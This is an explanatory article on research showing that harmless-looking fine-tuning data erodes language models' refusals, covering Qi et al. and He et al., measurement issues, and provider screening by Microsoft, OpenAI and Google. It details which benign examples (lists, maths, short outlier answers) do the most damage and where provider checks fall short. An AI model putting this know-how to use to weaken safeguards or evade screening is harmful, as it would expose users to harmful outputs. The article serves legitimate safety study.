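# Harmless-looking fine-tuning data that weakens a language model's refusals

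## How can harmless training data make a model less safe?

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished language model on a smaller set of examples, usually to suit it to one task or style. Several AI companies sell it as a service, in which a customer uploads pairs of requests and answers and gets a private version of the model trained on them. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon offered this or had announced plans for it by January 2024, according to Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024). Since 2023, researchers have found that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests even when nothing in the examples is harmful.

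A language model first learns from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). This alone does not give it a tendency to refuse harmful requests, such as a request for malware. Developers therefore train it further, mostly by two methods. In instruction tuning, they show the model requests paired with good answers, and the good answer to a harmful request is a refusal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they preferred. An aligned model is one that, after this training, is both helpful and disposed to refuse harmful requests.

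A language model learns to refuse during training, and it uses the same weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts) to refuse a request, write a recipe or write code. Fine-tuning changes those weights, so it can weaken refusals even when the data is harmless.

### What one training step does

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to give the answers in its training data. For example, the data might pair the request "How long do I boil an egg?" with the answer "About nine minutes for a firm yolk." Given the request, the model assigns a probability to every token that could start the answer. If it gives "About" a probability of 20%, the loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of 0.2, roughly 1.6. If it gives "About" a probability of 100%, the loss is zero. The software repeats this for each token of the answer and adds up the losses.

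Next it computes the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the weight change that training on this example would cause, and it moves all the weights a small distance so that the loss falls:

θ′ = θ − η ∇ℓ(z; θ)

Here θ is the weights, z is the egg example, ℓ is its loss, ∇ℓ is the slope of that loss with respect to each weight, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. After the step, "About" might have a probability of 21%. Real runs follow the same idea but average over a batch of examples and use a more elaborate update rule.

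Over a whole run, the aim is to make the uploaded answers as probable as possible. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the quantity to minimise as a sum over all the examples of

−log p(a | s, u; θ + Δθ)

where u is the user's request, a the answer to learn, s the system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) and Δθ the total change in the weights. Refusals of harmful requests appear nowhere in that sum unless the customer happens to have uploaded some. If they erode along the way, the loss does not register it.

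Whether the egg example erodes them depends on how its gradient lines up with others. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, use a standard approximation for what one step on z does to the loss on some other text z′:

ℓ(z′; θ) − ℓ(z′; θ′) ≈ η ⟨∇ℓ(z; θ), ∇ℓ(z′; θ)⟩

Let z′ be a harmful request followed by a helpful answer. The left side is then the drop in the loss on that answer. The right side multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the products. A positive total means that the step on the egg example has made the harmful answer slightly more probable, and a negative total means slightly less. The wording of the egg example enters only through its gradient, and two texts that have nothing in common for a human reader can have gradients that point partly the same way. A single step changes very little. But one pass through 50,000 examples in batches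 of 128 takes about 390 steps, and the small changes can add up. (The approximation itself is good only for one small step, so it cannot by itself predict where a long run ends.)

### Four meanings of "benign"

Papers on this subject usually call such data "benign", which can mean four things. The content may be harmless, meaning a careful reader finds nothing objectionable in the requests or the answers. The data may have passed a filter, which shows only that some classifier did not flag it. The person who uploaded it may have had an innocent intent. The data may also be harmless in effect, meaning the model refuses as reliably after training as before.

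Suppose a cookery website uploads 2,000 recipe questions with good answers to fine-tune a language model. The content is harmless and passes the filter, and the website only wants a cooking assistant. After training, the model answers 15% of a set of harmful test requests, up from 1%.

Now a different customer reads that this file weakens refusals and uploads an identical copy for that reason. Inspecting the file can't distinguish the two customers, because only their intent differs. A poison-control line uploads advice on what to do when a child swallows bleach. Its content and intent are both harmless, but a filter sensitive to talk of poisons may flag it, even though training on it might not weaken refusals at all.

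"Benign-looking" is a safer term than "benign" for examples that a filter or a human reader would judge harmless, because it leaves open both the motive behind them and their effect. "Benign" can confuse readers even within one paper. Qi and colleagues use it to describe the intent of users who damage a model by accident, but also to describe only the content of data when they write that attackers might deliberately look for "entirely benign datasets" that do the most damage.

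### The 2023 experiments

Qi and colleagues worked with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they could train only through OpenAI's service, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose weights Meta had released. Both models are now long out of date. They ran three kinds of test. The first used between 10 and 100 openly harmful examples. The second used ten hand-written conversations that contained no toxic material but trained the model to put obedience first. The third used ordinary public datasets, chiefly Alpaca and Dolly. Alpaca contains about 52,000 instructions with answers generated by an older OpenAI model, and Dolly contains about 15,000 written by employees of the software company Databricks.

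Before training, the researchers searched both datasets for sensitive phrases and removed the safety-related examples, 1,902 from Alpaca and 387 from Dolly. The results therefore apply to data with few or no refusals, which is probably what most customers' files look like, and not to the datasets as published. The researchers then trained the models for one pass through the data. They used the officially recommended settings for Llama-2, while OpenAI's service let them choose only the number of passes.

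To test the models, the researchers wrote 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories taken from the usage policies of OpenAI and Meta. GPT-4 received the policy, the instruction, the model's response and a scoring guide, and rated the response from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance with the harmful request). The harm score is the average of these ratings. The researchers also reported the share of responses rated 5. They used the same system prompt before and after training on each dataset, so a change in the prompt cannot explain any difference in the scores.

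| Model | Dataset | Harm score, before and after | Responses rated 5, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 1.29 → 2.47 | 5.5% → 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 1.25 → 2.11 | 4.5% → 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 1.05 → 1.79 | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 1.05 → 1.61 | 0.6% → 12.1% |

Safety fell in all four cases, though much less than with harmful data. A hundred openly harmful examples raised the harmfulness rate to 91.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 80.0% for Llama-2. The size of the drop in safety also depended heavily on training settings. With a higher learning rate and a batch size of 16 instead of 128, Llama-2's rate after training on Alpaca rose from 16.1% to 46.4%. More training did not always make things worse. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate on Alpaca fell from 31.8% after one pass to 23.0% after five, which the team attributed to overfitting that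 made the model worse at answering harmful requests too. The damage also varied by topic, and requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the weak spots.

Qi and colleagues ran existing moderation tools over their 100 openly harmful examples, and the tools did badly. OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged 17% of the requests and 21% of the answers. The GPT-4 judge gave all 100 examples the top harm rating, which suggested that a better filter could catch openly harmful data. But none of the tools, including the GPT-4 judge, flagged any of the ten obedience conversations. Even a perfect content filter would find nothing in Alpaca and Dolly, because they contain no harmful content. Qi and colleagues concluded that moderating training data may not be enough on its own. They also warned that attackers might look for the harmless data that most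 weakens a model's safety, and He and colleagues carried out such a search the following year for research purposes.

Filtering remains the obvious defence against openly harmful examples, ten of which were enough to make GPT-3.5 Turbo comply fully with 88.8% of the test instructions. But the Alpaca and Dolly results show that fine-tuning on clean data does not guarantee a safe model.

### How researchers measure the loss of safety

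Most later studies report an attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers. The name comes from work on deliberate attacks, but researchers also use it for accidental damage. The rate depends on what a study counts as answering.

The simplest way to measure attack success is to search each response for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and count every response without one as a success. He and colleagues compared this method with ratings from a judge model, GPT-3.5. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 openly harmful examples and gave it 520 harmful instructions, averaging the results over five runs. The attack success rate was 95.3% by refusal phrases and 65.8% by the judge's ratings of the same responses. The judge's figure counted only responses rated 5, and its scoring guide assigned a 2 to any response that merely repeated the request or opened agreeably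 but supplied no detail. At least 29.5% of the responses therefore contained no refusal phrase but still fell short of explicit, detailed help.

Searching for refusal phrases can misclassify safe responses as harmful and harmful ones as safe. Qi and colleagues describe a model that was asked for a scientific-looking article linking vaccines to autism and wrote one concluding that no such link exists. The phrase search counted the article as harmful because it contained no refusal phrase, while the GPT-4 judge gave it a 1, the lowest harmfulness score. In another case, the model gave real help with smuggling, but the phrase search counted the response as safe because it contained the word "illegal", which was on the list of refusal phrases.

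The researchers also applied five measures of harmfulness to the same responses from GPT-3.5 Turbo after one pass of fine-tuning on Alpaca. A search for refusal phrases counted 44.6% of responses as harmful, the GPT-4 judge 31.8%, and OpenAI's moderation tool 1.8%. Two toxicity detectors, Perspective and Detoxify, flagged less than 1%, because they detect abusive or explicit language and a polite guide to fraud contains none. Before fine-tuning, the phrase search had given 11.2% and the judge 5.5%, so both show a substantial drop in safety, though of different sizes. The judge's figure is more credible. Four of the researchers rated 400 responses themselves, and when the team reduced all ratings to harmful or harmless, agreement with GPT-4 was 0.79 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

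Even with a good judge, the measured rate of harm depends on the cutoff. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) applied eight common evaluators to identical responses from models that had been attacked through their prompts, not fine-tuned. On one set of 1,040 responses, a human annotator found 4.6% harmful. A judge using the 1-to-5 scale gave the same rate if a rating of 3 was enough, but 1.3% if only a 5 counted, which is the convention of Qi and colleagues. Counting only top ratings can therefore understate harm, just as counting missing refusals can overstate it. The choice of judge can even change which model looks safer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) cites an attack that succeeded on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge, but on 64% and 36%, respectively,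 under a ChatGPT judge.

Refusing and being safe are different things. A model can decline to give instructions and still say something useful about the dangers, or it can fail to refuse and produce nonsense. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends that researchers distinguish failing to refuse from giving useful help with a harmful request. This distinction matters more after fine-tuning, which can damage a model's ability to answer at all. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained models on multiple-choice science questions. Some of the models then replied to harmful requests with a single letter, and Llama Guard 3, a widely used safety classifier, marked many of those replies unsafe. The scores alone would therefore have made a broken model look dangerous. The results also depended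 on the choice of test questions. After training on school mathematics, an 8-billion-weight Llama model scored as safer than the original on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another.

Results also vary by chance. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained a small Llama model on Dolly five times, changing only the random seed, which sets things like the order of the examples. After four passes through the data, the model fulfilled 73% of harmful requests with one seed and 82% with another. A gap of a few points between two datasets, each tested once, may therefore be due to chance.

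## What do fine-tuning providers check?

A provider can check a fine-tuning job at three stages. When the customer uploads a file, the provider can run each example through a content filter, a classifier or model judge that labels text by the harmful material it contains. It can also judge the file as a whole, for instance by counting the flagged examples. After training, it can send harmful requests to the model and see how often the model refuses. Once the customer is using the model, the provider can filter or monitor the outputs.

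Microsoft and OpenAI both say they check the fine-tuning data and the finished model. Microsoft offers fine-tuning of OpenAI's models through its cloud platform, Azure, but runs its own checks. The same file and base model can therefore pass one company's checks and fail the other's.

### Checks on the uploaded file

Microsoft announced its checks in May 2024, along with fine-tuning for GPT-4. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which covers GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, describes one check before training and one after. Before training, Azure automatically searches the data for four kinds of harmful content: violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If it finds any above a set severity level, the job fails. Azure then tells the customer which categories it found and asks for corrected data, and does not charge for the job. Microsoft does not disclose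 the level, and customers cannot change it.

Azure checks fine-tuning data even for customers who may loosen other filters. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, a question on Microsoft's support forum, described an organisation that had permission to modify the content filters on its deployed models but whose fine-tuning job still failed. The error message gave a count of 70 for violence in the validation file (examples held back from training to measure progress) and referred to line numbers, so Azure evidently checks the file line by line. Ayala replied that the flagged lines were essential to the classifier the organisation was building, so a file can fail for its content even when the customer has an ordinary use for it.

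Different filters also give different results for the same file. *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't* (Cohen, 2024) describes a file for fine-tuning GPT-4o that Azure rejected, again for violence. Cohen had tried to clean the file with OpenAI's public moderation model, which scores a text between 0 and 1 for each kind of harm. Even with a cutoff of 0.001, low enough to catch very faint signs of harm, Cohen could not find what Azure had objected to.

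OpenAI has screened training data since it opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning in August 2023. It said then that it passed the data through its public moderation model and a second system powered by GPT-4 to preserve the default model's safety features. Qi and colleagues still managed to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 openly harmful examples through the same service that year.

OpenAI has said little about how its screening works now, but its error messages give some clues. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer quotes the message they received after trying to fine-tune GPT-4.1 mini. According to the message, OpenAI may have rejected the file for either of two reasons: it has "too many examples" that break the company's rules on use, or it tries to make the model produce answers that those rules forbid. The words "too many" imply that OpenAI tolerates some number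 of violating examples and judges the file as a whole.

The second ground could matter for benign-looking data because it concerns what the model would do after training. OpenAI has not explained whether it somehow predicts the data's effect or, more likely, has a model judge what the examples are meant to teach. Such a judge might detect the aim of something like Qi and colleagues' obedience conversations, but it would find no such aim in a file of recipes.

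The same customer reported that the public moderation model had flagged nothing, again at a cutoff of 0.001, and that GPT-3.5 had accepted the identical file. If so, OpenAI uses more than its public tool and screens more strictly for some models than for others. (The customer called the data clean but did not publish it, so outsiders can't tell whether the rejection was a mistake.)

Some of this vagueness was deliberate. In *Image fine tuning, false positive content policy violation*, a forum thread about rejected training images, someone who appears to work for OpenAI wrote that the company had kept its error messages "intentionally vague at first to prevent abuse". A precise message would help an honest customer fix a file, but it would also show an attacker which examples to rewrite. The same person could look up which images had caused the rejection, so OpenAI seems to record a result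 for each example even when it tells the customer only the result for the whole job.

Google publishes less about screening. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* explains how to upload a file and start a job but does not mention screening the file for harmful content. Google Cloud also publishes limits on dataset size, with a maximum of 10 million text examples for some models. Its API can report which examples a job dropped and why, but Google does not list the possible reasons. The API field for these reports refers to "truncated" examples, so the reason may often be length rather than safety. Google may well screen training data, but a customer could not tell from the guide.

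### Tests of the finished model

Microsoft's second stage comes after training and before the customer can deploy the model. Microsoft simulates a conversation with the model and measures how often it produces harmful content, using the same four categories as in the data check. If the rate is above Microsoft's threshold, the customer cannot deploy the model and gets a message naming the categories that failed. Again there is no charge. Azure records only whether the model is deployable, and the thresholds are fixed.

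Microsoft says that this stage uses Azure's built-in risk and safety metrics. According to a Microsoft note, its safety evaluations for customers' own applications can use a version of GPT-4o, fine-tuned for the purpose, to generate adversarial requests. Another GPT-4o then labels the risk in each answer as very low, low, medium or high. The check on fine-tuned models is probably similar, though Microsoft does not say which requests it uses or how many.

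A safety check can miss weakened refusals in categories it doesn't test. Microsoft's four categories do not include malware, fraud, economic harm or political campaigning, where refusals were weak in Qi and colleagues' tests. Suppose a bookkeeping firm fine-tunes a model on harmless invoices, and the model then helps with invoice fraud but still refuses requests for violent, sexual or hateful material and for encouragement to self-harm. The model would pass a test limited to Microsoft's four categories.

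OpenAI's list is longer. According to its *Supervised fine-tuning*, OpenAI assesses each finished model in 13 categories. Nine concern hate, threatening harassment, violence, sexual content, self-harm and sensitive data, some of which OpenAI splits into two. The other four are sexual content involving minors, propaganda, advice that violates OpenAI's policies, and "illicit" content, meaning advice or instructions on how to commit illicit acts. Fraud and malware would presumably count as illicit content.

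Each category has its own pass threshold. If too many answers in one category fail, OpenAI blocks the model from deployment and tells the customer which categories it failed. The customer can then add training data aimed at those categories and try again. OpenAI also advises customers to run their own evaluations. It does not publish the thresholds or the test requests.

A job log that a customer posted in *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3* shows the sequence in practice. OpenAI's system finished validating the files seven seconds after the customer submitted a job for GPT-4.1 mini. Training ended about 47 minutes after submission, and the system immediately created the fine-tuned model and began to evaluate it against OpenAI's usage policies. Eleven minutes later it was retrying a test named "refusals_v3", and after a third attempt the job failed because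 of an internal error.

The name of that test suggests that it measures refusals directly and that OpenAI has revised it at least twice. Such a test is well suited to harmless-looking data, which does its damage by weakening refusals. The test also appears to be compulsory, because this job failed when the test could not run, although nothing in the log indicates that the model had broken any policy.

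Both companies compare the fine-tuned model with a threshold, and neither describes comparing it with the model before training. The cookery assistant from earlier answered 1% of harmful test requests before fine-tuning and 15% after. It would fail if the provider allowed 5%, but pass if the provider allowed 20%, even though it had become much less safe. A provider that also compared the two rates could notice the change whichever threshold it used. It would then have to decide how much of a decline in safety to accept, since customers pay for fine-tuning to change how a model behaves.

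During training, OpenAI saves a copy of the model after each pass through the data, and customers can use the last three copies. OpenAI also does not say in its documentation whether its safety checks cover all of them or only the final one. This could matter because an earlier copy can be less safe than the final model, as happened when GPT-3.5 Turbo was fine-tuned on Alpaca.

A failed test can also be hard to interpret. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer described training data made up of requests to analyse data, each answered with a list of steps. A model trained on it passed OpenAI's checks, but when the customer repeated the job with the same data, random seed and settings, the new model failed. A reply said that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent a recurrence, so the fault probably lay with the check. However, a real loss of refusals could also cause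 a model trained on harmless-looking data to be blocked, and a customer can't tell from the block alone which has happened.

For Gemini, testing appears to be up to the customer. Google Cloud's guide offers an optional evaluation after tuning, in which the customer picks the measures and writes the judge's instructions. The example measures fluency. A customer could measure safety instead, but Google does not mention any safety test that a tuned model must pass before use.

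Even a compulsory test measures only how the model answers the requests in that test. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) warns that an attacker could train a model on innocuous-looking data so that the model behaves well under evaluation and becomes dangerous only under conditions the attacker knows.

### Filters and monitoring during use

The provider's last chance to catch a problem is while people are using the model. OpenAI said in *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) that it continuously ran automated safety evaluations on fine-tuned models and monitored how customers used them. A model that passed its first evaluation might therefore fail a later one, for instance after OpenAI had improved the test. The announcement doesn't give a schedule for the evaluations or describe what happens to a model that fails while in use.

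Google Cloud's *Safety (Responsible AI)* describes two layers of filtering for Gemini. One is always on and covers child sexual abuse material and the reproduction of copyrighted text. The other covers sexual content, hate, harassment and dangerous content, and customers set its thresholds. Google notes that this layer can block harmless answers and miss harmful ones. Microsoft also has content filters for deployed models, which Ayala's organisation had permission to modify.

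Unlike the model's own refusals, these filters are separate from the model, so fine-tuning does not change them. If harmless training data led a Gemini model to answer a request for dangerous instructions, the filter could still block the answer. However, Google does not specifically discuss tuned models in this context, and a customer who has set a lenient threshold gets less protection.

Google also watches for abuse by its customers. It uses automated classifiers to look for suspicious activity, and may then store the customer's prompts for up to 90 days while it investigates. Authorised employees can review flagged prompts, and Google can suspend a customer. But customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement are exempt from this logging by default, and others can ask for an exemption. For models that Google designates as "Advanced AI", including Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Claude Fable,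 it keeps logs of all prompts and responses for up to 30 days.

Monitoring a deployed model's answers can reveal weakened refusals only if someone sends a harmful request. A cooking assistant with weakened refusals could run for a year without producing a suspicious answer if its users ask only about food. When a harmful answer appears, the provider learns that the model is unsafe but not which training examples made it so.

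### OpenAI's withdrawal from self-serve fine-tuning

OpenAI is closing the service to which its checks apply. The company notified developers on 7 May 2026, and OpenAI has set out the closure in three steps:

- From 7 May 2026, organisations that had never run a fine-tuning job could no longer start one.
- From 2 July 2026, the same applied to organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days.
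- From 6 January 2027, the remaining active customers will not be able to create new jobs either.

Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models, which for most customers will be soon. OpenAI's fine-tuning guide lists only GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano for supervised training. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, GPT-4.1 nano will shut down on 23 October 2026, and the other two, with their fine-tuned versions, on 14 January 2027. A model trained in the first days of January 2027 will last little more than a week unless OpenAI provides dedicated capacity for it, which the company says may be possible in some cases.

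The October list also included fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, so outside researchers can no longer repeat the GPT-3.5 half of the 2023 experiments.

OpenAI gave commercial and technical reasons for shutting down self-serve fine-tuning. It told developers in an email that newer base models such as GPT-5.5 were much better at following instructions and formats (Sawers, 2026, *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*). Writing a good prompt had become "cheaper and faster", and OpenAI was seeing fewer uses that required fine-tuning. Sawers does not mention safety as a reason. One customer, in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, guessed that OpenAI was short of computing power.

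Other providers still offer fine-tuning, including for some of the same models. In February 2026, a Microsoft employee, davevoutila (2026), wrote in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* that existing Azure customers could keep training GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini until at least the end of September. Microsoft promised to allow training of GPT-4.1 until it retires the base model, and use of the resulting models for another year. Microsoft may therefore still be deciding which fine-tuned versions of OpenAI's models people can use after OpenAI has stopped running its own checks.

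When Sawers wrote in May 2026, Google still offered fine-tuning for Gemini, and Amazon offered it for Anthropic's Claude through its Bedrock platform. Anthropic first announced the Bedrock option in *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024). Companies can also download a model with public weights and train it on their own machines. No provider then inspects the data or the resulting model, and any testing is up to the company.

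### Which checks could notice benign-looking data?

A content filter can flag a harmless file only by mistake, but testing the model after training measures the file's effect regardless of its content. Before training, a provider could also try effect-based screening, which means judging the data by how it is predicted to change the model instead of by its content. None of the fine-tuning guides from Microsoft, OpenAI and Google describes this kind of screening.

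| Check | Who describes using it | Could it notice benign-looking data? |
|---|---|---|
| Content filter on single examples | Microsoft, OpenAI | No, except by a false alarm |
| Judgement of the whole file | OpenAI, in its rejection message | Only if it considers what the data would teach, and not just how many examples a filter flags |
| Effect-based screening | None of the three | Yes, if the prediction is good enough |
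| Test of the finished model | Microsoft, OpenAI | Yes, if the test covers the topics where refusals have weakened and the threshold is strict enough |
| Filtering or monitoring of live outputs | Microsoft, OpenAI, Google | Not the data itself, but possibly the harmful answers that result |

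## Which harmless examples do the most damage?

He et al. (2024) showed that some harmless examples weaken refusals much more than others, which must be true for screening data by its effect to make sense. After training on 100 random examples from Alpaca, Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 13.0% of harmful test requests on average. After training on the 100 Alpaca examples most similar to harmful ones, by a measure computed from the model itself, it answered 71.0%. With examples from Dolly, the figures were 8.2% and 53.3%.

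### Ranking examples by their resemblance to harmful ones

The researchers first used keywords to remove harmful content and refusals from both datasets, as Qi and colleagues had done. They built a reference set from ten requests for help with illegal activities, each paired with a harmful answer. No ordinary example looks much like these to a human reader, so the team compared ordinary examples with the reference set using two measures taken from inside the model.

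One ranking used the model's internal state, the long list of numbers the model computes as it reads a text. The researchers recorded this state at the end of each answer and picked the ordinary examples whose states were closest to those of the harmful ones. The other ranking used gradients. An ordinary example ranked high if training on it would push the weights in a similar direction to training on the harmful answers, and away from the direction of safe answers to the same ten requests. The team used only the first ten tokens of each answer for this ranking, because it is usually clear by then whether the model is refusing.

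The researchers trained the model on each set of 100 examples five times with different random seeds, making five passes through the data each time. The table gives the average attack success rates, measured with the GPT-3.5 judge described earlier. Before fine-tuning, the rate was 0%.

| Training data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| 100 closest by internal state | 71.0% | 31.8% |
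| 100 highest-ranked by gradient | 66.5% | 53.3% |
| 100 lowest-ranked by gradient | 3.8% | 17.5% |
| Whole dataset, one pass | 34.6% | 44.8% |

On Alpaca, the 100 examples closest by internal state did slightly more damage than 100 openly harmful examples, which gave 65.8%. They also did about twice as much damage as the whole dataset, even though five passes through them took 25 weight updates and one pass through Alpaca takes about 390.

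Ranking examples by internal states worked better on Alpaca, while ranking them by gradients worked better on Dolly. The best Dolly result varied much more between runs, with a standard deviation of 17.4 percentage points, compared with 2.0 for the best Alpaca result. The gradient ranking was also better at finding dangerous Dolly examples than safe ones. The 100 lowest-ranked examples gave a higher average rate than random examples did, though both figures varied widely.

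When the researchers used gradients to rank Dolly examples by their resemblance to harmful answers, without also comparing them with safe answers, the ranking was roughly backwards. The top 100 examples gave an attack success rate of 4.9%, and the bottom 100 gave 47.9%. The results also depended on which harmful examples the researchers chose. When they took their ten from hate speech instead of illegal activities, the rate for the top 100 Alpaca examples fell from 66.5% to 40.2%. The "most damaging examples" are therefore only the worst that a particular ranking found, and a different ranking might find worse ones.

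### Lists and maths

Many of the examples the researchers ranked highest were lists or maths problems. The top Alpaca examples by internal state were all lists, such as five ways to motivate yourself or four tips for saving money. Of the top 100 by gradient, 45 were requests for a list. With the hate-speech reference set, 32 of the top 100 were maths problems or unit conversions, some as simple as adding 2 and 6. In Dolly, about half of the top examples had answers that began as a list.

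To test whether these formats were damaging in general, the team picked 100 list examples and 100 maths examples at random from Alpaca, identifying them by phrases in the request such as "Give a list of" or "Calculate". Fine-tuning on the lists gave an attack success rate of 39.4%, and fine-tuning on the maths gave 56.3%, compared with 13.0% for random examples of all kinds. Both rates were lower than those for the top-ranked examples, so the rankings probably reflected something besides format.

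These results don't show whether the list format itself does the damage. People often ask for lists when they want tips or ideas, but rarely when they want a passage translated, so examples with lists may also differ from other examples in the kind of request or the subject matter. Either difference could be what weakens refusals. Even a ranking that predicts the damage well can't separate these explanations.

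He et al. took 100 random Alpaca examples and rewrote their answers as lists, for instance by putting "1." at the start. They didn't change the requests or the substance of the answers. The attack success rate rose from 13.0% to 55.5%. Since only the presentation changed, it must have caused the increase, at least for this model and dataset.

The test does not show which part of the presentation was responsible. It could be the opening number, the line breaks, or the similarity of all 100 answers. The rewritten answers did more damage than the natural lists, possibly because a request for a list does not always get a numbered one. In Alpaca, for example, the answer to a request to list three planets is "Mercury, Venus, and Earth." If the numbering causes much of the damage, a set that includes answers like this would do less harm.

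The evidence for maths is weaker because the researchers did not run a similar test for it. They did test a second source of maths, GSM8K, which has about 8,500 grade-school word problems. Training on 100 random GSM8K problems gave an attack success rate of 41.0%, with a standard deviation of 17.5 points. The 100 problems that ranked highest by gradient gave 53.4%, and the lowest gave 19.4%. This case is realistic because a customer might well fine-tune a model to improve its arithmetic.

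The model's maths accuracy was similar after training on each set. It solved 18.4% of 500 test problems before training, 21.0% after training on either the random or the highest-ranked problems, and 19.2% after training on the lowest-ranked. This suggests that a customer could train on safer examples and lose little accuracy. But even the best sets raised accuracy by only 2.6 points, so there was little improvement to lose.

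Ranking by internal state had worked best on Alpaca, but it gave the reverse order on GSM8K, where the top 100 problems gave 18.3% and the bottom 100 gave 47.3%. The highest-ranked problems did much less damage when the model trained on them in batches of 50 instead of 10 or 20.

### Do the same examples damage other models?

Luxi He and colleagues selected the Alpaca examples using Llama-2-7B-Chat, then trained a larger Llama-2, Meta's later Llama-3 and Google's Gemma on them.

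| Model | Random examples | Picked by internal state | Picked by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 13.0% | 71.0% | 66.5% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 28.8% | 71.8% | 61.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Chat | 25.9% | 57.0% | 43.3% |
| Gemma-7B-Instruct | 34.2% | 49.3% | 48.8% |

The chosen examples did more damage than random ones in every model, so whatever makes them harmful is not peculiar to the model that picked them. The advantage shrinks with distance from that model, however. It is 58 points for Llama-2-7B and 15 for Gemma, partly because random examples already did more damage to Gemma. (The researchers also trained Gemma at a lower learning rate, so the models are not strictly comparable.)

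For a provider, this means that a list of risky examples compiled with one model would be useful for another, but less so. Leaving out the riskiest examples also might not be enough, because a third of harmful requests succeeded against Gemma after training on unselected examples.

### Unusual examples

All of He and colleagues' rankings need a set of harmful answers for comparison. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) used no such set in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*. They reasoned that after safety training, ordinary, safe text is typical for a model and harmful text is unusual. Fine-tuning on harmless examples that are also unusual might therefore push the weights out of the safe region.

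One study measured how unusual each example was by how much one training step on it would reduce the model's loss on that same example. This score is high when the gradient is large, which tends to happen when the model assigns the answer a low probability. The researchers then trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on the 100 highest-scoring examples from each of two datasets, Alpaca and Dolly.

More than 90% of the selected examples had very short answers. In one, the question is how many strings a violin has and the answer is "Four". A few look like leftovers from building the dataset, such as the request "Test from Mike" with the answer "Answer from Mike".

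The team then tested length on its own by training on random examples grouped by answer length. Training on answers of fewer than four tokens produced very high harm scores, although the researchers tested this on only one of their 11 categories of harmful request. The resulting models were also nearly useless. When asked to recommend an addictive medicine, a model trained on single-token answers gave only the name of a drug. On MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, models trained on the unusual examples scored about 1.6, compared with 5.4 for the original model.

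Guan and colleagues therefore adjusted their measure to give more weight to longer answers. Models trained on the newly selected examples gave fuller responses and scored 3.5 to 3.9 on MT-Bench, but they were also more harmful. The table gives their harm scores, on a scale of 1 to 5, for Qi and colleagues' 330 instructions, averaged over three runs.

| Training data for Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | Dolly |
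|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 1.13 | 1.21 |
| 100 unusual examples, adjusted for length | 3.47 | 3.71 |
| 100 picked by He and colleagues' gradient ranking | 3.52 | 3.40 |
| Whole dataset | 1.38 | 1.61 |

The original model scored 1.18, and fine-tuning on 100 openly harmful examples raised the score to 3.55. Unusual examples therefore did about as much damage as examples chosen for their resemblance to harmful ones, and as harmful examples themselves. The small differences between the two selection methods are close to the variation between runs.

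The examples selected using Llama-2-7B also weakened refusals in two larger versions of Llama-2, with 13 and 70 billion parameters, and in four models from other families or generations (Llama-3, Qwen-2, Gemma-2 and an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model). In a separate comparison, fine-tuning Qwen-2-7B on the unusual examples gave a harm score of 3.22, versus 1.63 for random ones.

Few customers would fine-tune a model on only 100 examples, so the researchers also tested larger files. When unusual examples made up 1% of 2,000 Dolly examples, the model became noticeably more harmful than after training on 2,000 random ones. The damage could also outlast further training. A model trained on the unusual examples and then on 2,000 clinical questions still scored between 2.78 and 3.39, depending on the learning rate, compared with 1.31 for a model trained only on the clinical questions. Examples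 from He and colleagues' ranking did similar damage at first, but the damage persisted less, with scores between 1.62 and 2.13 after the further training.

### Do the two accounts agree?

Guan and colleagues' picks partly match He and colleagues'. They did not count how many of their picks were lists or sums, but they published five from Dolly. Two are bulleted lists, and one answers a question by counting how often a basketball player changed teams. The other two are less like lists or sums. One is a passage copied out in full as its own summary, and the other is the two-word answer "Moon River". Guan and colleagues also published five Dolly examples from He and colleagues' ranking. Four are numbered lists, and the fifth explains how to calculate a Chinese zodiac sign.

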